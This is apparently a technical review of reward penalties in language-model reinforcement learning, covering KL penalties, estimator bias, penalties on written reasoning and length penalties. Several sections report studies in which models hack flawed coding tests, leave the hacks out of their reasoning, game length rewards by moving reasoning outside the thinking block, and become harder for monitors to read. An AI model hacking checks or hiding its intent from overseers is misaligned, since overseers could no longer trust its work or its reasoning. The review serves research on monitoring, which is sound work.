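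A further theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. If the errors $X$ are heavy-tailed and the true value $V$ is not, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence, and no more true value than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. By contrast, if $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed and $V$ has no upper limit, the true value under the optimal policy grows without bound as $\beta$ falls to zero.

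The catastrophic policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will select them. With an ordinary penalty, they think it more likely that reward and divergence will both keep growing. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. They imagine a model that can adjust how often it exploits the reward, how severe each exploit is, and how good its other answers are. More severe exploits raise the reward without increasing KL, and when the reward is already large, the model gains more by letting its other answers get worse than by exploiting the reward less often.

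They measured two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case applies. Rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, for the Pythia model on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and for Starling on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards on random tokens were light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would almost never write it, since its log-probability is about −1,340. Using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

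So a KL penalty is a good defence against gibberish that scores well. The measurements are weaker evidence that it prevents fluent exploits, which a chat model might write far more often. Light-tailed rewards also suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and Kwa and colleagues say their independence assumption seems not to hold in practice. A designer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by bounding the reward, for example with a checker that gives only 0 or 1, but making rare outcomes more likely would still add little to the KL penalty.

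### A reference policy that imitates people

So far we have taken the probability $q$ of a harmful action under the reference policy as given. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ask what $q$ will be when the reference policy is a model of people who would never take that action. Imitation training makes the divergence from the people to the model small, but this is a weak guarantee. If people never do something and the model gives it probability 0.001, that divergence is only about 0.001. A policy that copies the model exactly incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

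Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator $\xi$. It weighs every computable hypothesis about how people act, giving a hypothesis whose program is $n$ bits long a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, and updates on what people have done. Let $K(\cdot)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces something, $U_m$ a utility function over $m$ steps, and $E$ an event that has never occurred before and occurs at time $t$. For any value $v$ below the best that $\xi$ considers achievable, there is a policy $\pi$ that achieves more than $v$ and satisfies

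$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < \frac{d + K(U_m) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(x_{<2t})\big)}{\log 2}$$

where $x_{<2t}$ is the history so far and $d$ is a small constant. In words, once something simple and unprecedented happens, nearly optimal pursuit of the reward costs little more than the length of a short description of the reward and the event, plus a technical term that a suitable choice of $v$ can help to keep small.

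Every hypothesis of the form "people act like this" has a variant, "people act like this until $E$ happens, and then pursue the reward", whose program is longer by a fixed number of bits, $\Delta$. The two make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no amount of past data can favour the first over the second. The imitator must therefore assign the switch a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. If $\Delta$ is 30 bits, a policy that switches with certainty has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 21 nats, however long it continues after the switch.

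More training data barely helps. It can include more of the simple events, leaving only more complex ones unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their criticism also applies to a limit on total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any event). Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal for the flawed reward, even when the reference policy copies people perfectly.

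One experiment tested part of the argument on a language model. Mixtral-8x7B played a student in a 256-token conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher, with Mixtral also serving as the reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune, because the reward from a good enough strategy could outweigh it, while a stronger penalty kept the agent from learning at all. The experiment therefore used a network that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

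The agent learned to send empty replies because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and silence from the teacher led to more silence. It used most of its KL budget in the first few turns to establish this pattern, and continuing it then added almost no divergence. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more scored replies. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained model better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent of transcript comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent. When the team lengthened the conversation and kept the total budget fixed, the divergence per token fell, but empty replies became no rarer with 10 nats and more common with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

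A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the reference policy shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data fell silent even that often. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model of them. The experiment supports the claim that simple behaviour uses little of the KL budget, but they acknowledge that it doesn't test whether near-optimal behaviour is simple in general. Mixtral is also far from the theorem's ideal imitator.

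The ideal imitator spreads probability too widely over actions in new situations, but neural reference policies can also fail in the opposite way. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks on demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Away from the demonstrations, the networks' predicted spread of actions $\sigma_0$ collapsed towards zero, when it should have grown. The KL divergence between two normal distributions contains the squared difference of their means divided by $2\sigma_0^2$, so the penalty became extremely large and kept the agent close to the networks' poor guesses. Which error a large language model makes probably depends on the situation, and so does the size of the penalty on unfamiliar behaviour.

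The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\alpha} \nu(a)$$

If three hypotheses give an action 30, 20 and 0 per cent, the imitator gives it zero. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than one, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true description of the people is in the set, $\nu_\alpha$ never exceeds their real probability for any action. A policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the people. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how many hypotheses stay in the set, and a small enough value keeps the true one in with high probability. Requests for help become rare over time because the sum of the cubes of their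 probabilities is finite. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They also accept that it might hold back an agent that could outperform people.

### When the estimator changes the penalty

Even a well-chosen reference policy restrains nothing if the code computes the wrong gradient. Let $\delta = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) / \pi(y \mid x)$. Two common estimates of the KL divergence from a sampled text are

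$$k_1 = -\log \delta, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log \delta$$

Both estimates have the right average, because $\delta - 1$ averages zero over the policy's own samples. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or include it in the loss, the function that the software differentiates. These options are not equivalent, because changing the parameters also changes which texts the policy samples, and differentiating the estimate alone leaves out that effect.

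With $k_1$ in the loss, the reference policy drops out of the derivative, and what remains averages zero. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, trained a small mathematics model this way and got curves almost indistinguishable from those with no penalty. With $k_3$ in the loss, as in the popular algorithm GRPO, the pull towards the reference policy is proportional to $1 - \delta$, when it should be proportional to $-\log \delta$. For a text whose probability has risen from one in a million to 1 per cent, the factor is just under 1 when it should be 9.2. For a text that has become a thousand times rarer, it is −999 instead of −6.9.

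Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared all four combinations on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters:

| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable, and more accurate |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several coefficients |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
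| $k_3$ in the loss | Biased | Stable, but less accurate |

With $\beta$ at 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.0 per cent on a mathematics test with $k_1$ in the reward and 61.3 per cent with $k_3$ in the loss. On college physics, which was not part of the training, the scores were 50.8 and 42.9 per cent. A log of the KL divergence can be accurate in all four cases, so it measures how far the model has moved but not whether the penalty is holding it back. Liu and colleagues prove that half the squared log ratio in the loss also gives the correct gradient when the model trains on its own fresh samples.

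### Current practice

Early work on language models set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted $\beta$ automatically to reach it, which in effect allows the policy a set amount of divergence. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reports that developers who keep the penalty now mostly use a small fixed coefficient. Some recent recipes omit it. GLM-5 dropped it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert's team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The model card for Ai2's *tmax 8b* (2026) accordingly lists a KL coefficient of zero.

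*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the penalty, the objective does not refer to the base model. But Lambert cites evidence that models trained on their own samples tend to find solutions close to where they started, and the DAPO model stayed near its base at most tokens. Lambert also considers rewards from automatic checks much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. Instead of the penalty, many recent recipes limit how far the model may move from the copy that generated the current batch of text, and TMax ignores updates on tokens where the two differ too much. Because developers keep replacing that copy with newer versions, this limit slows the drift from the original model but does not cap it.

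Some recipes still need a KL term. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a KL coefficient of 0.005 stabilized training when the samples came from out-of-date versions of the model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL term got worse over training when the only reward came at the end of a task, although the KL penalty in that paper measured divergence from the policy that had generated the samples. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces, using a reward that checks one recorded step at a time. Scores on those single steps tracked success on complete live tasks much more closely with a KL penalty than without one.

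## Penalties that fall on a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, often between two tags, and then gives an answer, such as a number or a piece of code. The reward usually depends only on the answer, which a checker tests by running the code or comparing the number with the correct one. A penalty can apply to the reasoning, the answer, or both. A KL penalty normally applies to every token, including those in the reasoning.

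Developers use models' written reasoning to supervise them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, often a second language model, to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a task. In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. If training changes the reasoning but not the behaviour, the monitor loses its best evidence.

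### How one penalty divides between two parts

Write $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer. The KL divergence then splits exactly into two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, z)}\right]$$

The first term grows when the model writes reasoning that the reference policy would rarely write. The second grows when the model gives answers that the reference policy would rarely give after that reasoning.

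Suppose a flaw in the tests for a coding task lets a program pass without solving the problem. The reference policy writes about the flaw in one attempt out of a thousand, and then always exploits it. After ordinary reasoning, it exploits the flaw one time in a hundred. Training can produce a policy that always exploits the flaw in either of two ways, with these divergences in nats:

| What the trained policy always does | Reasoning | Answer | Total |
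|---|---|---|---|
| Writes about the flaw, then exploits it | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Writes ordinary reasoning, then exploits it | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Both policies earn the same reward, so a penalty on all tokens favours the one whose reasoning gives no sign of the exploit, while a penalty on the answer alone favours the one that writes about the flaw. The first result depends on how often the reference policy exploits the flaw after ordinary reasoning. If it did so only once in ten thousand attempts, the total for the policy that gives no sign of the exploit would be 9.2 nats, and a penalty on all tokens would favour the policy that writes about the flaw.

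The formula for the optimal policy gives the general rule. When the reward depends only on the answer,

$$\pi^*(z \mid x, y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x, y)$$

At the optimum, then, the trained model mentions the same fraction of its exploits as the reference policy does, though the reference policy rarely commits any. In the example, that fraction is about one in eleven. So in theory a KL penalty need not make reasoning misleading. Actual training can be worse, because many implementations put the penalty in the loss, where the gradient treats each token separately and holds the preceding text fixed. A sentence about the flaw then incurs its full penalty, with no offset for making the later exploit less surprising.

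### An experiment with and without the penalty

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), studied this in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. They used reinforcement learning to train open-weight models on coding problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. Three vulnerabilities in the environment let a program pass the tests without a real solution. The system prompt told the models about these vulnerabilities and asked them not to use them. The models received reward for passing the tests, plus a little for putting their reasoning between the right tags, but none specifically for hacking. Honest attempts almost always failed, and the models learned to hack with and without a KL penalty.

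A language model then judged whether the reasoning matched the code. The researchers call reasoning unfaithful when it doesn't match, for example when a model hacks the tests without mentioning this in its reasoning. They trained their main model, Olmo-3-32b, with three random seeds. Without the penalty, it learned to hack and wrote openly about it. With the penalty, its reasoning was consistently less faithful. They trained Qwen-2.5-32b with one seed, and its reasoning was unfaithful about 70 per cent of the time even without the penalty, and close to 100 per cent with it. The difference for Qwen could partly be chance, so the main evidence comes from Olmo.

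The penalty was small, with a coefficient of 0.02, and the KL term made up roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the total loss. UK AISI cites earlier research in which a 1 per cent share was enough to bias a model and restrict its exploration. Such a small penalty could also matter for a simpler reason. Once a model can hack without reasoning about it, the reward no longer depends on what the reasoning contains, so it does not counteract even a weak penalty on the reasoning.

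When the team applied the KL penalty only to the code, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half, to roughly 50 per cent. The two-term formula predicts a decrease, but direct pressure on the reasoning tokens can't be the whole explanation, because about half the reasoning still failed to match the code without that pressure.

In another run, the team kept the full KL penalty and subtracted 0.5 points whenever the judge found a mismatch, while a successful hack earned 4 points. Almost all the reasoning became faithful, though the model kept hacking. But the same judge applied the penalty and measured the result, so the model may have partly learned to satisfy that judge. Checking the transcripts with a different judge would be a better test. The team was also unsure whether optimizing for faithfulness would eventually make the reasoning unreliable as evidence.

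The models that hacked openly, either because they had no KL penalty or because training rewarded faithfulness, also showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour on separate evaluations. UK AISI suggests that a model that reasons about its hacks may absorb the misbehaviour more deeply than one that has only memorized them. If that is right, rewarding faithful reasoning without fixing the flawed tests makes the hacking visible but increases misalignment elsewhere. Fixing the tests avoids this tradeoff because the model then has no hack to learn.

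### Why the reasoning and the code came apart

The team's preferred explanation is suppression. At first the model reasons about the hack, but the reference policy would rarely write such words, so the penalty makes them less likely, while the reward preserves the hack itself. This accounts for the effect of removing the penalty. The team also found that reasoning tokens diverged much less from the reference policy in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in the run that rewarded faithfulness. This is weaker evidence for suppression, because reasoning that omits the hack will resemble the reference policy's regardless of why the model omits it.

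They considered several rivals:

- The models may simply have kept a habit, from earlier training, of writing about earnest problem-solving. This could explain Qwen's high rate without a penalty, but not Olmo's open reasoning.
- The same three hacks worked on nearly every problem, so the models may have memorized a response that needed no reasoning. But Olmo faced the same three hacks without the penalty and still described them.
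- A model might work out the hack in its internal activations and have no use for written reasoning. The team would expect such a model to misbehave more widely than one that had memorized the hacks, and the unfaithful models did not show much more misbehaviour elsewhere. They concede that the two are hard to tell apart.

These explanations can work together. Once a model has memorized a hack, it no longer needs the reasoning, so the KL penalty can remove that reasoning without reducing the reward. When a hack is hard enough to require written reasoning, the team expects the reward to outweigh the penalty and preserve the reasoning. They therefore tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could identify flaws in several existing test environments without reasoning first, and the models almost always could. The test measured whether the models could find the flaws,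 not whether they would exploit them, which safety training usually prevents.

The team relates its results to a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which splits the total reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning. The two parts conflict if reasoning that scores well on the second cannot describe the computation needed to score well on the first. In that case, the framework predicts obscured or unfaithful reasoning. A KL penalty on the reasoning tokens acts as an implicit reward on the reasoning, so the second part is present even when a developer scores only answers.

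UK AISI argues that companies that claim not to optimize their models' reasoning should therefore report any such implicit rewards. Entropy terms and some forms of distillation (where one model learns from another's token probabilities) could also affect the reasoning, though the team thinks these are less likely to push it in a particular direction.

How often this happens in commercial training is unknown. Companies rarely disclose whether they use a KL penalty, and several recent open recipes omit it. The three hacks were easy and worked everywhere, and the prompt described them. But the team notes that the flaws they exploited had existed in Anthropic's production training environments, and calls for tests with larger models and more realistic tasks before anyone draws firm conclusions.

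### A penalty on shortcuts that reached the reasoning

A KL penalty discourages talk of hacking only because such talk is unusual. A penalty on the hacking itself can discourage the talk directly if whoever assigns the penalty can read the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

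Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

Someone who tracked hacking by its vocabulary would have seen it fall by more than half, when it had actually increased. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 went unmentioned. If the number of hacks grew by 26 per cent, as the features associated with them did, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 went unmentioned. The number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

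In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. The penalty may not have caused the increase in hacking, because reinforcement learning on a flawed reward can produce more hacking without any penalty on reasoning, as it did with Olmo. To the extent that the model took the same shortcuts and just stopped mentioning them, the change was relabelling. It was also substitution, because the reasoning became less useful to a monitor. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

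OpenAI had earlier obtained a similar result by deliberately optimizing a model's reasoning directly. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its finding that doing so can quickly lead models to hide their intent while they continue to hack.

### Evidence from frontier training

Large training runs have given more reassuring results, at least where developers tried to leave the reasoning alone. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some evaluations, researchers changed something in the task and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps the model took, or predict a property of the output such as reward hacking. Monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. OpenAI concluded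 that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not materially degrade monitorability, but that two runs could not rule out harm at much larger scales.

The evaluations could detect damage. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that they detected the decline when researchers deliberately put reward pressure on the reasoning. The finding is also compatible with UK AISI's, since OpenAI describes its models' reasoning as a private space that training does not punish. It does not show that penalizing that reasoning would be harmless.

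OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally given some graders access to the reasoning while training several released models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the company's investigation. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5 per cent of the training samples. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training stages. Redwood mostly accepted OpenAI's conclusion that substantial damage was unlikely.

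Redwood's main reservation was that an average score can hide the loss of rare statements. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1 per cent of the affected samples, and the grader marks down only those. They would make up about 15 samples in every million, but frontier training is so large that this might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. The monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of the reasoning would not have changed. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed statements of this kind at perhaps 3 per cent. It reports a similar accident at Anthropic, where graders could see the reasoning in 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes for three models. Redwood also warns that training pressure on answers can spill over into reasoning, and thinks this may matter more than small amounts of accidental grading.

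More recent tests are less encouraging than OpenAI's two runs. TNW (2026) reported that when OpenAI's Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Penalties are only one possible cause. OpenAI points out that larger models can do more of their thinking in their activations, which would make them harder to monitor even if their reasoning were never penalized.

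## Length penalties and reasoning moved under another label

Developers often penalize the length of a model's reasoning even when they leave its content alone. Long reasoning uses computing power and makes users wait, and much of it seems to add little. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys research that found that a model's first pass at a problem usually contains the right answer, and that later checks and alternative solutions rarely improve accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li et al., 2026) divides reasoning into steps and measures how much each one raises the probability of the correct answer. Only 4 per cent of steps had a gain above 0.5, and longer responses had a smaller share of such steps.

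Every token adds computation and waiting time, whether it comes before or after the reasoning ends. Some length penalties count only part of the response, so the optimizer can move reasoning into the part that isn't counted.

### Four ways to charge for length

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward for each token in a response. If a correct answer is worth 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.0001, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.5. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) objects that this penalizes tokens in essential steps as much as tokens in needless elaboration. The penalty can also teach a model to give up on hard problems. Suppose the model solves a problem one time in ten, using 8,000 tokens per attempt. Its average reward for trying is −0.7, while a wrong guess of 100 tokens gets −0.01.

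Many designers therefore charge only correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda |y| & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A quick wrong guess now earns no more than a long failed attempt. The coefficient still has to be small, because at 0.0001 a correct answer of more than 10,000 tokens earns less than a wrong one. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that this kind of reward often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one remedy: estimate difficulty from the model's accuracy over several attempts, and penalize length more on easy prompts.

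A third option is to set a target length. The L1 method puts an instruction such as "Think for n tokens" in the prompt and includes a length penalty in the reward. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for hitting an exact length can pad its reasoning with repetition. Its own models predict what a shopper will search for next, and their training penalizes only reasoning above a budget, and only when the prediction is good enough. Compared with training on quality alone, the full method cut the median reasoning length from 62 tokens to 14 and raised the quality score from 73.2 to 78.6 per cent.

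Li and colleagues set the target at the median length of the correct answers to the same problem. A response 50 per cent longer than the target incurs a penalty of $0.5\lambda$, most of which falls on the steps that contributed least. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method cut the average length from 9,775 to 3,486 tokens and raised accuracy from 47.7 to 53.4 per cent. Length penalties can thus produce large, real reductions in length.

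The fourth form gives a higher reward for a correct answer when the model skips its thinking block (the tagged reasoning before the answer), regardless of how many tokens the response uses.

### Rewards for an empty thinking block

Hybrid reasoning models can reason at length or answer directly. In early ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3, the user chose which. In *Learning When to Think*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) wanted the model to choose based on the problem's difficulty. They noticed that small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 sometimes closed the thinking block immediately if the prompt ended with an open block and an ellipsis. Their method, AutoThink, builds on this behaviour in three stages of reinforcement learning. A thinking answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, while a non-thinking answer earns 2 if correct and −1 if wrong.

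The tags alone decide which kind of answer it is. A response that closes the block immediately counts as non-thinking, even if the model then reasons for thousands of tokens in the part meant for the solution. If moving the reasoning leaves the accuracy $p$ unchanged, the expected rewards are

$$\text{thinking: } p \qquad\qquad \text{reasoning after the block: } 2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

Reasoning after closing the block earns more on average than reasoning inside it whenever $p$, the model's accuracy with reasoning, is above one half. Suppose the model solves 80 per cent of some class of problems by reasoning and 60 per cent by answering directly. Reasoning inside the block and answering directly both earn 0.8 on average, while closing the block first and then reasoning earns 1.4.

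The first stage of AutoThink adds a correction to stop the model from always choosing the same mode, but it also means that relocating reasoning gets the higher reward in more cases. With typical settings, if three quarters of the answers in a batch are thinking answers, the reward for a thinking answer is only 0.5 if it is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. Relocated reasoning then gets a higher average reward than a thinking answer whenever the model is right more than 25 per cent of the time.

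Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, tested the 1.5-billion-parameter AutoThink model on AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems. After the first stage, its non-thinking answers averaged 10,845 tokens and its thinking answers averaged 11,976. One non-thinking answer contained "Wait" and "Alternatively" and closed the thinking block a second time. Tu and colleagues also acknowledged that their models sometimes reasoned after the block ended.

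If the problems answered with and without the block were equally hard, skipping it would save only 1,131 tokens, not the nearly 12,000 it appears to save. The rest, about nine tenths of the apparent saving, would be tokens moved outside the block. But the model chose when to use the block, so the problems may have differed in difficulty. The shift was also less extreme on easier tests, such as a set of olympiad problems where the averages were 3,806 and 10,033 tokens.

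AutoThink still saved computation overall. The first-stage model averaged 11,701 tokens on AIME24, down from 16,865 for the original model, while accuracy fell slightly from 28.6 to 27.1 per cent. The third stage added a reward that depends on the length of the whole response, and the average non-thinking answer on AIME24 fell from 7,870 to 4,537 tokens. This drop would be expected if penalizing all tokens discourages the model from moving its reasoning under another label.

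### Caps on direct answers

AdaptThink, a method from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, asks for as many non-thinking answers as possible without a loss of accuracy. In practice, it adds a bonus $\delta$ to the reward for an empty block:

$$A(x,y) = \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{block is empty}] + R(x,y) - \bar{R}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$$

Here $\bar{R}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's average accuracy on the problem. With $\delta$ at its default of 0.05, training favours a direct answer only if it lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points. The original model almost never skips the block, so Zhang and colleagues force half the training samples to begin by closing it. On three mathematics tests, their method shortened a small model's responses by 53 per cent and raised accuracy by 2.4 points.

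A model that moves its reasoning into a non-thinking answer loses no accuracy and would receive the bonus on every problem. AdaptThink therefore gives non-thinking answers a lower token limit than thinking answers, but the limit is the same for every problem. Gan and colleagues explain why a single limit works poorly when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose that reasoning at length about a simple sum takes 600 tokens, while a direct solution to an olympiad problem takes 900. Any limit low enough to reject the relocated reasoning would also reject the direct solution. In their tests, AdaptThink's non-thinking answers still averaged 4,076 tokens on AIME24.

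Thinking-Based Non-Thinking (TNT) sets a separate limit for each problem. The model answers the problem several times, and some of those answers use the thinking block. The solutions that follow the block in those answers should contain little further reasoning, so their average length indicates how long a direct answer needs to be. Gan and colleagues set the limit at twice that average, or at 1,000 tokens if no answer used the block. If the solutions average 450 tokens, a direct answer may use 900. The rewards are:

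| Response | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking, within the limit | 2 | −1 |
| Non-thinking, over the limit | −2 | −2 |

On five mathematics tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893, while its accuracy rose from 37.0 to 41.0 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter model's average output fell from 9,833 tokens to 4,760, and its accuracy rose from 53.0 to 54.2 per cent. The smaller model's non-thinking answers averaged 837 tokens, compared with 2,281 for AdaptThink and 5,876 for the first stage of AutoThink. Thinkless, which first fine-tunes the model on about two million examples, had a shorter average of 402 tokens, but it used the non-thinking mode for at most 5 per cent of the answers on any test.

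To see whether the limit was responsible, Gan and colleagues removed it and trained with AutoThink's basic rewards. They then counted how often words typical of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", appeared in non-thinking answers:

| Training step | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

This is better evidence of a cost shift than the AIME24 averages because it shows relocation growing during training, with only the reward changed.

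Most of the tokens saved came from shorter thinking answers, though, and the limit doesn't explain those. The small TNT model used the non-thinking mode for under 2 per cent of its AIME24 answers and for no more than 30 per cent on any test. The rewards don't depend on the length of thinking answers, but one likely cause of the shortening is that training cut responses off at about 16,000 tokens, so a longer answer could not earn any reward.

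TNT also leaves some room for models to relocate their reasoning. The rewards do not keep the solutions in thinking answers short, and the limit would rise if those solutions grew longer. Gan and colleagues rely on the models' earlier training to prevent this. Their word count could also miss reasoning that uses other words. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty on the words themselves, which reduces the reward for correct answers containing "wait", "hmm" and similar markers on tasks where they don't belong. A model could avoid that penalty by reasoning just as long without those words.

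When answers are very short, a format rule can stop a model from moving its reasoning into the answer. RecGPT's length penalty counts only the reasoning, but a response with an explanation after the predicted search is treated as a failure and scores −1. A mathematics solution has to include some steps, so relocated reasoning is much harder to distinguish from the solution itself.

### Reasoning with the switch off

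Models may reason in their answers without being rewarded for it. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking modes off or, in one case, at the minimum. Another language model judged whether the text around each answer contained an actual step of inference, and five human annotators agreed with its judgments 98.8 per cent of the time on average.

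| Type of question | Reasoning visible, thinking off | Reasoning visible, also told to answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

On open-ended questions, the strict instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points in the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled. The researchers also started the response for four of the models with "The answer is" and an open box, and accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 83.8 to 32.8 per cent.

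The open-ended tests were all mathematics, so Lei and colleagues checked whether the type of question mattered apart from the subject. They rewrote the same mathematics questions in all three forms and tested them on one model, Qwen3-32B. Visible reasoning appeared in 37 per cent of responses when the model only had to confirm a proposed answer, and in 90 per cent when it had to produce one.

The study did not train any models with a length penalty, so it cannot show that penalties cause relocation. It does show that long non-thinking answers are weak evidence of relocation unless someone has measured how the model behaved before the penalty. It also suggests why an optimizer would move reasoning rather than remove it. The models needed much of this visible reasoning to answer correctly, so removing it would often reduce the reward.

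### How GRPO dilutes the penalty for long wrong answers

A training algorithm can also create an incentive about length that nobody intended. GRPO, which many of these methods use, samples a group of responses to each prompt and measures how far each reward is above or below the group's average. The original algorithm divides this advantage, $A$, by the length of the response, so the update gives each token a weight of

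$$\frac{A}{|y|}$$

When an answer's advantage is divided evenly among its tokens, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gives each token a penalty of 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only 0.00025 if it is 4,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer a quarter as much. For correct answers the effect is reversed, because training reinforces each token of a shorter answer more strongly. Padding also dilutes a KL penalty averaged over tokens.

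*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and warned that it may make incorrect responses progressively longer. Its corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the division by length, along with a division by the spread of rewards within the group. The correction improved token efficiency, but according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), it also makes the gradient noisier.

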